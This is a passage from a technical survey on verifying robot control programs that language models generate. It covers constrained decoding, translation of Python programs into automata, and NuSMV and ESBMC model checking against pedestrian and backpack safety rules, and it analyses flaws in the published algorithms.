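Wu and colleagues compared SELP with several alternatives on 500 test tasks, each with one to five rules. One alternative, from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), also detects violations with an automaton, but it then sends the model an explanation of the violation and prompts it for another step. Another searches all the plans that the formula allows, for up to 300 seconds.

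| Method | Safe plans, drone | Safe plans, blocks | Planning time, drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 30.8% | 2.2 s |
| Code as Policies | 10.6% | 10.2% | 1.0 s |
| Automaton with re-prompting | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28.1 s |
| Search through all plans | 84.6% | 74.0% | 140.7 s |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 69.6% | 2.9 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 s |

Masking accounts for 14 points of SELP's result with the drone and 24 points with the blocks. The gap between SELP and GPT-4 is less informative, because SELP's planner was trained on at least about 30,000 example plans for each kind of task, while GPT-4 was given three. SELP still produced no safe plan in about 5% of tasks in one setting and 6% in the other. Some of these failures probably come from wrong formulas, which make the mask enforce the wrong rule.

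SELP relies on the next line of a plan being the next action, so it does not extend directly to programs. In a program with a loop or an `if`, the next action depends on what the robot senses, so an unfinished program already represents many possible runs, and a mask would have to be correct for all of them. The 2024 method of Yang, Ward and colleagues avoids this problem by waiting until the program is complete.

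*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces both kinds of limit on plans. Its decoder applies syntax rules to tokens, and applies preconditions, goals and ordering to whole actions, which it treats as single symbols. This separation reduces the memory needed for decoding from over 107 terabytes to under 2 gigabytes. In a test on a real tabletop robot, every plan satisfied its preconditions and goals, but the guarantee covers only encoded constraints.

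### Finding out what the program takes for granted

The prompt may not include enough information to determine whether a precondition holds. For example, if a robot has to put something in a drawer, the right program depends on whether the drawer is locked. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi et al., 2025) presents NeSyRo, a system that checks for such missing information before it runs the program.

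In NeSyRo, a language model first writes a specification of the task and a program, and Z3 checks the program against the specification. If the program fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again. NeSyRo then scores each of the program's calls in order by multiplying two numbers. The first is a confidence value between 0 and 1, calculated from the probability that a language model assigns to the code for that call. The second is 1 if a symbolic planner finds the call feasible given what the robot has observed, and 0 otherwise.

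When a call's score is too low, the model writes a short probing program to get the missing information, for example by checking whether the drawer is locked or turning on a light to find it. The probe must pass the same checks before the robot runs it. NeSyRo then rewrites the call using the new observation and scores it again.

Ahn and colleagues tested this in a simulator and on a real robot arm, with ten trials per condition, and withheld some of the facts the robot needed. When more than half of the essential facts were missing, NeSyRo completed 45% of the long simulated tasks, and *Code as Policies* completed none. *Code as Policies* still completed none when only a solver check was added, because a solver cannot supply facts that nobody has observed. With all the facts available, NeSyRo completed 65% and *Code as Policies* completed 40%.

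On the real arm, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5% of trials across four types of task, against 10.6% for *Code as Policies*. Irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7. In simulation, removing the planner's verdict from the score lowered success from 61.9% to 44.3%, and removing the language model's confidence value instead lowered it to 37.1%.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards, wrote the programs for these results. With OpenAI's stronger o3, *Code as Policies* completed 45% of the long simulated tasks with missing facts, and NeSyRo completed 75%. Better models therefore help a great deal, but in this test they did not make the probing unnecessary.

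NeSyRo's solver check gives a weaker guarantee than a check against a designer's rules, because the same model writes the program and the specification. If the model misunderstands the task, both can contain the same mistake. The scoring also treats the program as a fixed sequence of calls and evaluates each call based on what the robot has observed so far, so it cannot rule out violations caused by later changes, such as a second pedestrian arriving. Someone also still has to define every skill's preconditions and effects in advance.

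### How high-level the functions should be

Fu and colleagues also varied the functions. Their high-level set includes functions that return an object's position or a suitable way to grasp it. The low-level set replaces these with their components, such as a function that finds an object's pixels in an image and one that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. They ran seven tasks with 100 trials each. The average success rate fell at every step from high-level functions with perfect perception to low-level functions without usage examples.

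At the lowest level, no model matched the human programmers' 88.5%, although the programmers could debug their programs and the models had only one attempt. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Code that failed to run explains only part of the decline.

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the dependence on human-designed functions to perception. A program uses a detected position without checking that it is correct, and rearranging the program's calls cannot make the detector more accurate. Errors also compound, so ten calls that each work 95% of the time all succeed in only about 60% of runs.

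High-level functions also suit verification better because their meaning is easier to state. `stop()` corresponds to an obvious proposition, but a function that returns seven joint angles does not, and a designer would need a long calculation to connect it with a rule about pedestrians. But a fixed set of high-level functions limits what a program can do. Models given low-level functions wrote programs that tried a second way of finding an object when the first failed, and the high-level set could not express this. High-level functions also leave more code unchecked, because the check assumes that each function works.

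Low-level functions become more practical when the model gets several attempts. Given usage examples and, after each attempt, a written description of how the scene had changed, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions than it had in a single attempt with high-level ones. Fu and colleagues also had the model collect recurring helper functions from successful programs into a library of nine. All nine perform geometric calculations, such as turning a depth image into points in space, and none reads a sensor or moves the robot. A designer could permit helpers like these without assigning them propositions, and treat the result as unknown wherever a program branches on it.

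How finely to divide functions that sense or act depends on the safety rules. Separate driving functions like those in VASO are useful if some rule allows one and forbids another. Otherwise, they give the model more functions to misuse without strengthening the proof.

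## Translating the program into an automaton

The model checker cannot read Python, so once a program has passed the static checks, Yang, Ward and colleagues convert it with an algorithm called Exe2FSA. It takes the program and the designer's description of the robot, and returns a program automaton, which represents the orders in which the program can call its functions.

### Building the automaton from pieces

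Each state of the automaton is labeled with the set of action propositions that are true there. A state where the program calls `stop()` has the label {stop}, and a state where it only checks a condition has an empty label. Sensed propositions such as "pedestrian" appear as conditions on the transitions instead, because they depend on the surroundings.

Each condition specifies whether each sensed proposition is true or false. An arrow marked "pedestrian" therefore represents one transition for each combination of truth values in which "pedestrian" is true, and an arrow marked "True" represents one for every possible combination.

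The algorithm works as follows:

1. A standard parser turns the program into a syntax tree.
2. Exe2FSA creates a start state with an empty label.
3. It goes through the statements in order. If a statement matches one of its built-in rules, a component called the keyword processor returns a small automaton for it. Otherwise, Exe2FSA calls itself on that part of the tree.
4. It adds the small automaton to what it has built and connects the two with an unconditional transition.

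In outline, the rules of Yang, Ward and colleagues are these:

- A call to an actuation function becomes a state with that function's proposition as its label.
- Several calls in a row become a chain of such states.
- An `if` becomes a state where the program checks the condition. One transition leads to the body and another goes past it.
- An `else` receives the transition for a false condition. An `elif` becomes a further `if`.
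- A `while` is like an `if`, but the program checks the condition again after the body.
- A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop.

### Two short programs

Two programs written for illustration show the rules at work. Program A is a shorter version of the right-turn program that failed its check:

```
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
velocity_publisher()
```

Program B has `while` in place of `if`:

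```
while pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
velocity_publisher()
```

Both automata have four states: guard, where the program checks for a pedestrian, then stop, publish and end. Both start in guard. The label of stop is {stop}, the label of publish is {publish velocity}, and the other two labels are empty. These are all the transitions:

| Current state | Condition | Next state in A | Next state in B |
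|---|---|---|---|
| guard | pedestrian | stop | stop |
| guard | no pedestrian | publish | publish |
| stop | True | publish | guard |
| publish | True | end | end |
| end | True | end | end |

Temporal logic describes infinite traces, so the end state leads back to itself and the trace continues after the program finishes. The automata differ only in what follows a stop, where program A drives and program B looks again. This is why A breaks the pedestrian rule and B obeys it.

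*VASO* writes its automata in NuSMV's input language. In the same language, the transitions of program B could look like this:

```
next(state) := case
    state = guard & pedestrian : stop;
    state = guard              : publish;
    state = stop               : guard;
    TRUE                       : end;
esac;
```

NuSMV uses the first line whose condition is true, so the second line applies only when no pedestrian is in view.

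### What counts as a step

The translation also settles what "next step" means in a rule. In the two automata above, a step is either one action or one check of a condition. This leaves open what to do with a condition that contains two sensing calls:

```
if not pedestrian_observed() and not car_observed():
    velocity_publisher()
```

With a single guard state for the whole condition, the robot drives only if neither a pedestrian nor a car was in view one step earlier, and the program obeys the pedestrian rule. With one guard state per call, a pedestrian can come into view while the program is checking for cars. The robot then drives at the next step anyway, so the program breaks the rule.

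Python makes the two calls one after the other, so separate states are closer to what happens. But if both calls finish within a few milliseconds, a designer may reasonably treat them as simultaneous. In one backpack program, a single line checks for both the backpack and a person, and Yang, Ward and colleagues represent it as a single condition in their automaton. The designer should make the same choice for every program, or the same rule will mean different things in different checks.

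### Why the automaton must include every real run

Yang, Ward and colleagues state a correctness requirement for Exe2FSA. If a program can call the functions f₁, f₂, ... in that order, then

F_C(f₁) F_C(f₂) ... ∈ Traces(𝒜 ⊗ TS).

Here 𝒜 is the program automaton, TS is the environment model, and ⊗ forms their product, the automaton that runs the two together. The formula requires every sequence of calls the program can make to be a trace of the product. Each call is a separate step in the formula, so a translator that puts two sensing calls into one guard state satisfies it only if those two calls count as one.

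The requirement matters because a passed check shows only that every trace of the product obeys the rule. If every real run is among those traces, every real run obeys the rule too. Extra traces that the program could never produce can cause false alarms, as treating a result as unknown does, but they cannot make a program that breaks the rule pass.

A missing trace does more damage. Suppose a program has a thousand possible runs and the automaton leaves out one. The model checker examines the other 999 and reports a pass, with no indication that a run is missing. If the robot drives at someone in that run, the program has been verified as safe when it isn't.

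A good translation includes all of the program's real runs and as few others as possible. An automaton that allows every possible order of calls includes all the real runs of any program, but it fails almost any rule. *Sound and Precise Symbolic Automata Model for Stateful Software Systems* argues that existing ways of obtaining automata from software all either leave out real runs or allow too many others. Some methods learn an automaton by asking questions, such as whether a guessed automaton matches the software, but in practice nobody can answer that question perfectly. Methods that extract the automaton from source code, such as Exe2FSA, often rely on restrictive assumptions.

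Yang, Ward and colleagues do not prove that Exe2FSA meets its requirement, so it's worth checking the algorithm itself.

### A problem in the printed algorithm

The pseudocode connects each new piece with two lines, which in plain words are:

```
add transition (current, True, entry of new piece)
current = entry of new piece
```

After adding a piece, the algorithm should continue from the place where that piece ends. These lines continue from the place where it begins.

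For program A, the algorithm adds the piece for the `if` statement, and `current` becomes guard. It then adds publish with an unconditional transition from guard. The resulting automaton has two mistakes. It allows the robot to drive straight after seeing a pedestrian, which the program never does, and it lacks the transition from stop to publish that the program uses.

The extra transition causes false alarms. Program B would fail the pedestrian rule because its automaton would also go from guard to publish with a pedestrian in view. The missing transition could let a bad program pass. Suppose the robot must not drive at the step right after a stop, G(stop → X ¬publish velocity). Program A breaks this rule whenever it detects a pedestrian, but it passes the check because in the faulty automaton the robot never drives right after a stop.

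The diagram for three calls in a row has four unconditional transitions, one more than a chain from the start state through three calls needs. On a more charitable reading, the fourth leads back to the start state. Each piece would then end where it began, and continuing from its entry would make more sense. Program A could get from stop to publish through guard, but that route has an extra step, so the made-up rule would still pass.

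Judging by their results, Yang, Ward and colleagues probably ran a program that differed from the pseudocode. In their counterexample for the right-turn program, the robot drives after a stop. The model checker could not have found this counterexample without a transition from stop to publish, which the pseudocode does not produce.

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on predicting whether a plan complies with a rule written in English, reprints the algorithm in an appendix with the two lines unchanged. This makes a typing error in a single paper a less likely explanation, but the reprint may simply be a copy, so it is weak evidence of how the software works. VASO's published algorithm instead connects the actions in a straight chain and has no step for branches, although the examples printed beside it include an `if`. Anyone who builds a translator from these papers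 will have to work out the connections themselves.

The published rules also don't cover nested statements. They show a single call as the body of each `if` and `while`, and the pseudocode passes any statement that begins with a keyword directly to these rules. But the right-turn program that passed has an `if` and an `else` inside a `while`, so the working version must handle nesting.

### A version with explicit exits

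Both problems go away if each piece keeps a list of its exits. An exit is a state together with the condition under which the program leaves the piece from that state. The main functions could look like this:

```
def sequence(statements):
    entry, exits = translate(statements[0])
    for statement in statements[1:]:
        next_entry, next_exits = translate(statement)
        for state, condition in exits:
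            add(state, condition, next_entry)
        exits = next_exits
    return entry, exits

def if_statement(test, body):
    guard = new_state()
    entry, exits = sequence(body)
    add(guard, test, entry)
    return guard, exits + [(guard, negate(test))]

def while_statement(test, body):
    guard = new_state()
    entry, exits = sequence(body)
    add(guard, test, entry)
    for state, condition in exits:
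        add(state, condition, guard)
    return guard, [(guard, negate(test))]
```

The function `translate` checks the statement's type and calls the matching rule. For an actuation call, it creates one state with the right label and returns it with a single exit, whose condition is True. `if_statement` and `while_statement` call `sequence` on their bodies, so statements can be nested to any depth.

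For program A, `if_statement` returns two exits: stop with the condition True, and guard with the condition "no pedestrian". When `sequence` reaches the next statement, it connects both to publish. For program B, `while_statement` connects stop back to guard and returns only one exit, guard with the condition "no pedestrian". Connecting publish to end, and end to itself, completes the two automata in the table.

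The common statements `break` and `return` require small additions to the translation. A `break` adds its state to the exits of the surrounding loop, and a `return` leads directly to end. The backpack programs use both.

### Variables and stored sensor readings

Yang, Ward and colleagues leave variable assignments out of their automata because they consider the assignments irrelevant to the rule. This is safe if a variable only supplies an argument that doesn't affect any proposition, such as the outdoor robot's speed, but not if the program branches on the variable.

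Program C, also written for illustration, stores a sensor reading and uses it one call later:

```
seen = pedestrian_observed()
stop()
if not seen:
    velocity_publisher()
```

A naive translator might replace `seen` with the call that produced it and treat the third line as `if not pedestrian_observed()`. The resulting automaton would go from the reading to stop, then to a guard state, and from there to publish only if no pedestrian is in view. In this automaton, the robot never drives immediately after a step with a pedestrian, so program C passes verification.

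The real program can break the rule. No pedestrian is in view when the first line runs, so `seen` is false. The robot stops, and a pedestrian walks in front of it. `seen` is still false, so the robot drives. The trace is { }{stop, pedestrian}{publish velocity}, and the naive automaton cannot produce it.

One exact translation keeps a separate copy of the stop state for each value of `seen`. If the program saw a pedestrian, it goes to the first copy and then to end. If it did not, it goes to the second copy and then to publish, whatever the sensor would report by then. Testing `seen` is not a separate step because it calls no function. However, each stored yes-or-no value can double the number of states that come after it, so ten of them can multiply the states by 1,024.

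A translation that takes less work treats `seen` as unknown. A single stop state then has unconditional transitions to both publish and end. This translation is an over-approximation, which means it includes every real run and possibly some impossible ones. Checking it also reveals the violation in program C.

Leaving `seen` unknown can cause a false alarm, though. Without the line `stop()`, the program checks for a pedestrian and immediately acts on the answer, so it obeys the rule. But the automaton still contains a run in which the robot sees a pedestrian and drives anyway. A translator could start with this version, which takes less computation, and switch to separate copies for programs that fail verification.

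### Arithmetic and loop bounds

The programs in *RepV* show that much ordinary generated code falls outside the keyword rules. One program walks a four-legged robot 9 metres forward to an entrance at 0.5 metres per second, checking for obstacles every 0.1 seconds in a loop that begins `while elapsed < duration`. No sensed proposition corresponds to that condition. The loop runs about 180 times, so an exact automaton would need about 180 copies of the loop's body.

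Treating the condition as unknown lets the loop end after any number of rounds, including none. We can still check a rule that the robot must not move forward right after detecting an obstacle, because the program checks for an obstacle before each forward command. A rule about how far the robot walks would be impossible to check this way.

A translator can handle a counted loop such as `for _ in range(3)` by copying its body three times or by treating its condition as unknown. Suppose the robot dog's program calls `stop()`, then `signal()` three times in a loop, then `navigate()`, and a rule forbids navigating right after a stop. If the automaton allows the loop to run zero times, it contains a run that goes from `stop()` directly to `navigate()`, which causes a false alarm. Using three copies of `signal()` removes that run. Copying is usually better for short loops with a fixed count. The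 same program in RepV has an inner loop of ten rounds, a count that a translator could find by calculating `int(1.0 / 0.1)`.

### Helper functions and recursion

A translator can replace each call to a helper function with a copy of the function's body. RepV's program for a drone that flies in a square needs a separate copy for each call, because it calls one helper five times with a different velocity each time, and the velocity determines which propositions are true. The helper returns true or false, and the program stops if it returns false. In each copy, the translator can connect `return True` to the next side of the square and `return False` to the end of the program without losing information.

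Copying a function into each place that calls it never finishes if the function calls itself. If that call is the last thing the function does, the translator can replace the recursion with an equivalent loop. In other cases, a finite automaton can't always track how many calls are still open. The translator can over-approximate by keeping a single copy of the function and letting it return to every place that calls it, but this adds runs that enter from one place and return to another. Rejecting recursion is simpler, and robot programs seldom need it. A static check can detect recursion by listing which functions call which and looking for a cycle.

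### Exceptions and threads

The program for the four-legged robot also contains the line `turn_duration = math.abs(1.57 / turn_speed)`. Python's `math` module has no `abs` function, so the program as printed would stop with an error after the robot walked its 9 metres. A translator that leaves out assignments would omit this line and produce an automaton in which the robot turns and carries on. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues report running the program on a real robot, so the version they ran must have been different from the printed one.

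Such failures are common enough to plan for. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists run-time failures as one result of generating robot programs without correctness guarantees.

The safe approach is to assume that any line may fail and add an unconditional transition from every state to the end state. This rarely changes the result for rules that only forbid actions, since a stopped program makes no more calls, but it matters for rules that require an action. For example, one of VASO's rules is that the robot must stop at the step after it sees a person. With the extra transitions, every program that looks for people fails this rule, because it might crash just after seeing someone.

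A drone like RepV's keeps its last commanded velocity until it receives another command, so it may keep moving after its program fails. A designer can prevent this by running each generated program inside a wrapper that calls `stop()` after any error. The automaton's error transitions then lead to a stop state. If the program catches its own errors with `try` and `except`, each state inside the `try` block needs a transition to the code that handles the error.

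A translator should reject programs that start threads. With two threads, the next call might come from the other thread, so "next step" would no longer have a clear meaning. A model checker could still handle the number of states, since two threads with 20 states each have 400 combinations. VASO likewise covers only skills that run one after another.

### Verifying the Python directly

Some tools check Python without first reducing it to calls and conditions. *ESBMC-Python* (Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues, 2024) presents one that parses the program into a syntax tree, infers the type of each variable and adds it to the tree. The tool then translates the program into a simpler intermediate language and from there into logical formulas, which a solver of the same kind as Z3 evaluates. It found a real problem in the Ethereum Consensus Specification, the rules by which computers on the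 Ethereum blockchain agree on its contents.

Types are hard to handle because Python determines them only when the program runs. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool and its relatives, ESBMC-Python rejects or over-approximates the parts of a program where a type remains ambiguous. It also assumes that input from outside the program could have any value, much as the environment model does with sensor readings.

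ESBMC, the underlying verifier, checks for standard errors. For C programs, *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) lists division by zero, integer overflow and access outside an array, among others. None of these errors concerns how a system behaves around pedestrians. Users can also add assertions, statements that must be true whenever the program reaches them. Yang, Ward and colleagues count ESBMC-Python among the traditional methods that can verify robot plans, but object that users must supply complete knowledge of the task to build a model of the plan.

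For safety rules, though, a designer can get around this limit by replacing the robot's functions with stand-ins that keep track of the rule:

```
pedestrian = False

def pedestrian_observed() -> bool:
    global pedestrian
    pedestrian = unknown()
    return pedestrian

def stop():
    global pedestrian
    pedestrian = unknown()

def velocity_publisher():
    global pedestrian
    assert not pedestrian
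    pedestrian = unknown()
```

Here `unknown()` stands for an arbitrary true-or-false value that the verifier chooses. Each function counts as one step and sets a new value for whether a pedestrian is in view. The assertion fails if the robot drives in the step after a pedestrian was in view. Program A can fail it when a second pedestrian arrives during the stop, but program B cannot. A verifier that supports these features would also catch the violation in program C without special treatment, because it keeps the value of `seen`.

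The automaton handles loops better than ESBMC, which is a *bounded* model checker. *Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Open-Source C Projects via Bounded Model Checking* (2023) describes how ESBMC replaces the loops and branches in a C program with jumps and unrolls each loop up to a limit k. With k = 20, a check of program B covers a robot that waits up to 20 rounds for the road to clear. The automaton covers a wait of any length with two states, guard and stop.

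ESBMC can sometimes remove the limit with k-induction. It first shows that the assertion holds for the first k rounds, and then that if the assertion has held for any k rounds in a row, it also holds in the next one. This should be easy for program B, since the robot drives only after a check that found no pedestrian. For loops with complicated variables, the second step may fail even when the program is correct.

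Assertions also can't express rules that are not safety properties, such as a rule that the system must eventually reach the kitchen. And someone has to write the stand-ins for each rule, whereas a model checker takes the formula directly.

A designer could use both kinds of tool on the same program. A Python verifier can look for errors that would stop the program partway, such as a division by zero, and follow the arithmetic that the automaton leaves out. The designer can then use the automaton to check the order of the calls in loops of any length.

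## Checking the automaton against a model of the environment

The program automaton represents how the robot responds to each sensor reading, but not which readings can follow one another. An environment model supplies that information, and the model checker analyzes the two together.

### An environment in which anything can happen next

Yang, Ward and colleagues use the most permissive environment model. Its states are the combinations of sensed propositions described earlier, and every state has a transition to every state, including itself. With n sensed propositions, the model has 2ⁿ states and 4ⁿ transitions. The outdoor robot senses only pedestrians, so its model has two states and four transitions. Ten propositions would give 1,024 states and 1,048,576 transitions.

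Nobody has to know anything about the robot's surroundings to build this unrestricted model, and in NuSMV nobody has to list its transitions either. For program B from the previous section, these lines supply everything except the program's own transitions and a header:

```
VAR
    pedestrian : boolean;
    state      : {guard, stop, publish, end};
INIT
    state = guard
LTLSPEC
    G (pedestrian -> X (state != publish))
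```

The environment model consists only of the declaration of `pedestrian`. The code gives no rule for the variable's next value, so NuSMV considers both values at every step. NuSMV is a symbolic model checker that describes large sets of states with formulas instead of visiting each state, so a million transitions are not necessarily too many.

The product combines the program automaton with the environment model. Each of its states is a pair (p, q), where p is a state of the program and q is a state of the environment. Yang, Ward and colleagues define it as follows:

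- The product starts in the program's start state, with any state of the environment.
- It can move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) if the program goes from p to p′ when the readings are those in q, and the environment model has a transition from q to q′.
- The label of (p, q) contains the action propositions of p and the sensed propositions of q.

Under the second rule, the program reacts to the readings in q, which may have changed by the time it reaches p′.

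### The verdicts on programs A and B

Program A stops once if it sees a pedestrian and then drives. Program B keeps checking and stopping until the road is clear. Each automaton has four states and the environment has two, so each product has 4 × 2 = 8 states:

| Program state | Pedestrian in view | Next program state in A | Next program state in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| guard | yes | stop | stop |
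| guard | no | publish | publish |
| stop | yes | publish | guard |
| stop | no | publish | guard |
| publish | yes | end | end |
| publish | no | end | end |
| end | yes | end | end |
| end | no | end | end |

Each product state has two successors, because a pedestrian may or may not be in view at the next step. Each product therefore has 16 transitions, and the model checker has to examine each one only once, however long the robot might wait at the roadside.

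The rule G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity) forbids going from a "yes" row to publish. Program A does this in the third row, so it fails with the counterexample

{pedestrian}{pedestrian, stop}{publish velocity}.

In program B, the only row that leads to publish is the second, where no pedestrian is in view, so B passes.

Program B would fail if it ended with two calls to `velocity_publisher()` in a row. A pedestrian could come into view during the first command, and the second would follow without another check. The counterexample is { }{pedestrian, publish velocity}{publish velocity}. To pass, a program that sends a series of velocity commands has to check for pedestrians before each one.

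The empty start state that Exe2FSA puts before every program also affects some verdicts. If there were no start state, a program consisting only of `velocity_publisher()` could not break the rule, because no step would come before the command. The start state adds a step in which a pedestrian may be in view, so the program fails. Failing is the more useful verdict, because the program moves the robot without checking for pedestrians.

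The unrestricted model is less suitable for rules that require something to happen. Program B fails the rule F publish velocity ("the robot eventually drives") because the pedestrian might never leave. B would still fail even if a designer assumed that the road keeps becoming clear, because the pedestrian could be out of view every time the robot stops and back in view every time it looks. B passes if the road is repeatedly clear for two steps in a row, because the robot looks during at least one of them.

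### Why timing decides the verdict

Program B fails G(pedestrian → ¬publish velocity), a rule without X that may seem a more natural way to protect pedestrians. The rule forbids the robot from publishing a velocity command in any step when a pedestrian is in view. In the counterexample, { }{pedestrian, publish velocity}, the road is clear when the robot looks, and a pedestrian appears in the next step, when the robot drives.

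With the unrestricted model, every program that can reach a velocity command fails this rule. The environment can move to any state at every step, so if the product can reach a program state, it can reach that state with every combination of readings. The same problem affects any rule that allows an action only under certain readings in the same step.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, defines the product differently. It checks driving plans that a language model wrote in prose. In its product, each transition has a label containing an action and the readings that triggered it. Seeing a clear road and driving is then a single step, and a pedestrian who arrives afterward belongs to the next step.

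If program B's checks and actions share steps in this way, both of its verdicts change:

| Rule | Action comes one step after the reading (2024) | Action and reading share a step (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity) | B passes | B fails |
| G(pedestrian → ¬publish velocity) | B fails | B passes |

The failure in the top row has the trace {pedestrian, stop}{publish velocity}. The robot stops for a pedestrian, finds the road clear at the next step and drives, as it should. Program A fails in all four cases. A designer therefore has to know how the product handles time before deciding whether a rule needs an X.

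VASO's code and rules use the same timing. Its NuSMV code sets the next action from the current readings, and its rules about reactions use X. For example, G(people_observed → X stop) requires the robot to stop at the step after it sees a person. VASO's automata have no separate steps for checking, so a robot that keeps seeing a person can stop at every step.

Program B would fail that rule because its automaton returns to guard after each stop. If the pedestrian is still in view during a stop, the next step is a check, which does not have the label "stop". Verification then reports a violation even though the robot is standing still the whole time. Merging each check with the action before it would remove this false alarm.

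### The driving and backpack demonstrations

For the driving demonstration, Yang, Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the outdoor robot's functions and the task of turning right at a 90-degree intersection. They varied the random seed and got two programs. The first, the right-turn program described earlier, failed for the same reason as program A, while the second passed. When they ran both on the robot, the first sent a velocity command with a pedestrian in view, and the second made the turn safely.

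Two programs are too few to show reliably how often such mistakes occur. But the same model wrote both from the same request, so a good result from one prompt is no reason to skip the check on the next program.

In the backpack demonstration, the indoor robot's rule is G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask). The first program looks for the backpack only once, and the model checker returned the counterexample "¬backpack ∧ ask". The run with the person who answers "no" produces this counterexample, and so does a simpler run in which the backpack disappears before the first person comes in.

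The second program checks for both the backpack and a person in the line before it asks. Yang, Ward and colleagues report that it passes, and they ran it successfully on the robot.

However, it should fail by their own definitions. The rule has no next operator (X), so the trace {person, backpack}{ask} violates it. The person and backpack are present when the robot looks but absent when it asks. Any program that can reach `ask()` would therefore fail the check.

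The 2024 version of the paper includes no NuSMV code that shows how the check worked, so any explanation is an inference. Most likely, the backpack check paired each action with the readings that triggered it, as in the 2023 definition. The request would then occur in the same step as the person and the backpack, and the second program would pass. The counterexample, which puts the missing backpack and the request in one step, also fits this explanation. But under that pairing, a program that stops for a pedestrian and drives once the road is clear would fail the driving rule, so the two demonstrations would need different conventions. The rule used in the check may instead have had an X operator that the paper leaves out.

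The code printed in the 2023 paper doesn't resolve this. One of its rules forbids turning right in the same step as a pedestrian is on the right. The code sets the next action from the current readings and lets the readings change freely, so a pedestrian can appear just as the vehicle turns. Taken literally, the code would reject the right-turn controller that passed all the rules in the paper, while the written definition of the product would accept it.

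Under the 2024 definitions, writing the rule as G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → X ¬ask) avoids the problem. This rule allows the robot to ask only if the person and the backpack were both in the room one step earlier. The second program satisfies it and the first does not. The backpack could still disappear between the check and the question, but no program can prevent that.

### Removing changes that cannot happen

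The 2023 paper describes how to build a smaller environment model from knowledge of the system. The algorithm starts with one state for every combination of propositions. It adds a transition between two states only if the system allows that change, then deletes the states that have no transitions. For a traffic light with the propositions "red", "yellow" and "green", this reduces eight states to three. The deleted states include those with two colors at once and the one where the light is off.

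Restricting the model can greatly reduce the number of states. The paper's driving interface has ten sensed propositions, including three for traffic signals and three for pedestrians in different positions. An unrestricted model of these would have 1,024 states. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues instead built a small model for each of several situations, such as a traffic-light intersection, a two-way stop and a roundabout, and combined them.

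A smaller model also causes fewer false alarms. Suppose a robot sees a green light and drives at the next step, and a rule forbids driving in any step when the light is red. The program fails in the unrestricted model, where the light can change from green to red, but passes in a model where green can only stay green or turn yellow. Rules without the X operator become usable again, because a reading now limits what can be true at the next step.

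The danger is that someone removes a transition that can happen. The traffic-light example contains this mistake: the text describes a light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, but the listed transitions run in the opposite direction, from green to red to yellow and back to green. Under the listed transitions, a program that sees a yellow light and drives at the next step passes a rule against driving on red, because the light is green by then. If the light behaves as the text describes, it turns red and the program breaks the rule.

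Reversing the arrows would not be enough, because the example has no transition that lets a color last more than one step. A program that detects red and drives at the next step would pass the check because the model's light turns green after one step, although a real light may stay red for many steps.

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues prove that if the environment model includes every transition the system allows, a controller that obeys a rule in the model also obeys it in operation. Any real run that broke the rule would also exist in the model, and the model checker would have found it. If a transition is missing, the guarantee no longer holds. The researchers suggest using recorded runs to look for missing transitions, and describe the unrestricted model as the conservative choice, though it requires more computation.

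Some knowledge is hard to express by removing transitions. A designer might want to assume that the backpack cannot vanish between the check and the question. If the state {person, backpack} could lead only to itself, the second backpack program would satisfy the rule as printed. But the person and the backpack would then stay in the room forever, so the model would exclude the case where the person leaves with the backpack. To limit the assumption to a single step, the designer would need an extra variable that records whether the robot has just checked.

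The transitions also don't depend on what the robot does. The model needs the transition from "no backpack" to "backpack", even though backpacks don't appear by themselves, because the proposition refers to the room the robot is in and can become true when the robot drives to the lounge. Without that transition, the model has no run in which the robot starts in a room without the backpack and finds it in another.

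A sensible approach is to start with the unrestricted model and remove a transition only when a counterexample depends on it and someone can explain why the transition is impossible. Each removal is then a written assumption that a tester can try to disprove. For the outdoor robot, removing any of the four transitions would gain nothing, because pedestrians can appear and disappear at any time.

### Where the rules come from

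In the 2024 method, the designer supplies the rules along with the interface. The 2023 paper takes its rules from the task designer or from existing rule books, and lists 15 for driving. One forbids a right turn while a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right.

A rule has to use the interface's propositions because the product's labels contain nothing else. One example of NuSMV code printed in the paper declares the variable `green_left_turn_light`, but the rule refers to `left_turn_light`. Such a mismatch does little harm, since NuSMV stops with an error on an undeclared name.

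The result is worse if the tool accepts the unknown word. The 2023 paper treats any term in the rules that is not a sensed proposition as an action. If a designer added a rule about cyclists to a system with no proposition for them, "cyclist" would become an action. No controller would perform it, so G(cyclist → F stop) would always pass.

A rule can also be too broad even if it uses the right words. The rule G(¬green traffic light → ¬go straight) is reasonable at a traffic light, but at the two-way stop, which has no traffic light, it forbids a vehicle from ever going straight.

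The 15 rules also amount to fewer than 15 separate tests. One requires the vehicle always to stop, go straight, turn left or turn right, but the action variable in the printed code has only those four values, so every controller passes. The right-turn rule described above implies two others, which forbid the same turn when a car is coming from the left and either the light is not green or there is a stop sign. The share of rules passed is therefore only a rough measure of safety.

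### A misplaced "not"

The second driving rule in the 2024 paper is G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop). As noted earlier, the ¬ before "stop sign" is probably a mistake. With it, the condition before the arrow is true in only one of the eight combinations of truth values for the three sensed propositions, when a stop sign is in view but no pedestrian or car is. Without it, the condition would still be true in only one combination, when none of the three is in view.

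Three short programs show what difference this makes with the unrestricted environment model:

| Program | Rule as printed | Rule without the extra ¬ |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only if it sees a stop sign | fails | passes |
| Stops only if none of the three is in view | passes | fails |
| Drives, then stops without checking | fails | fails |

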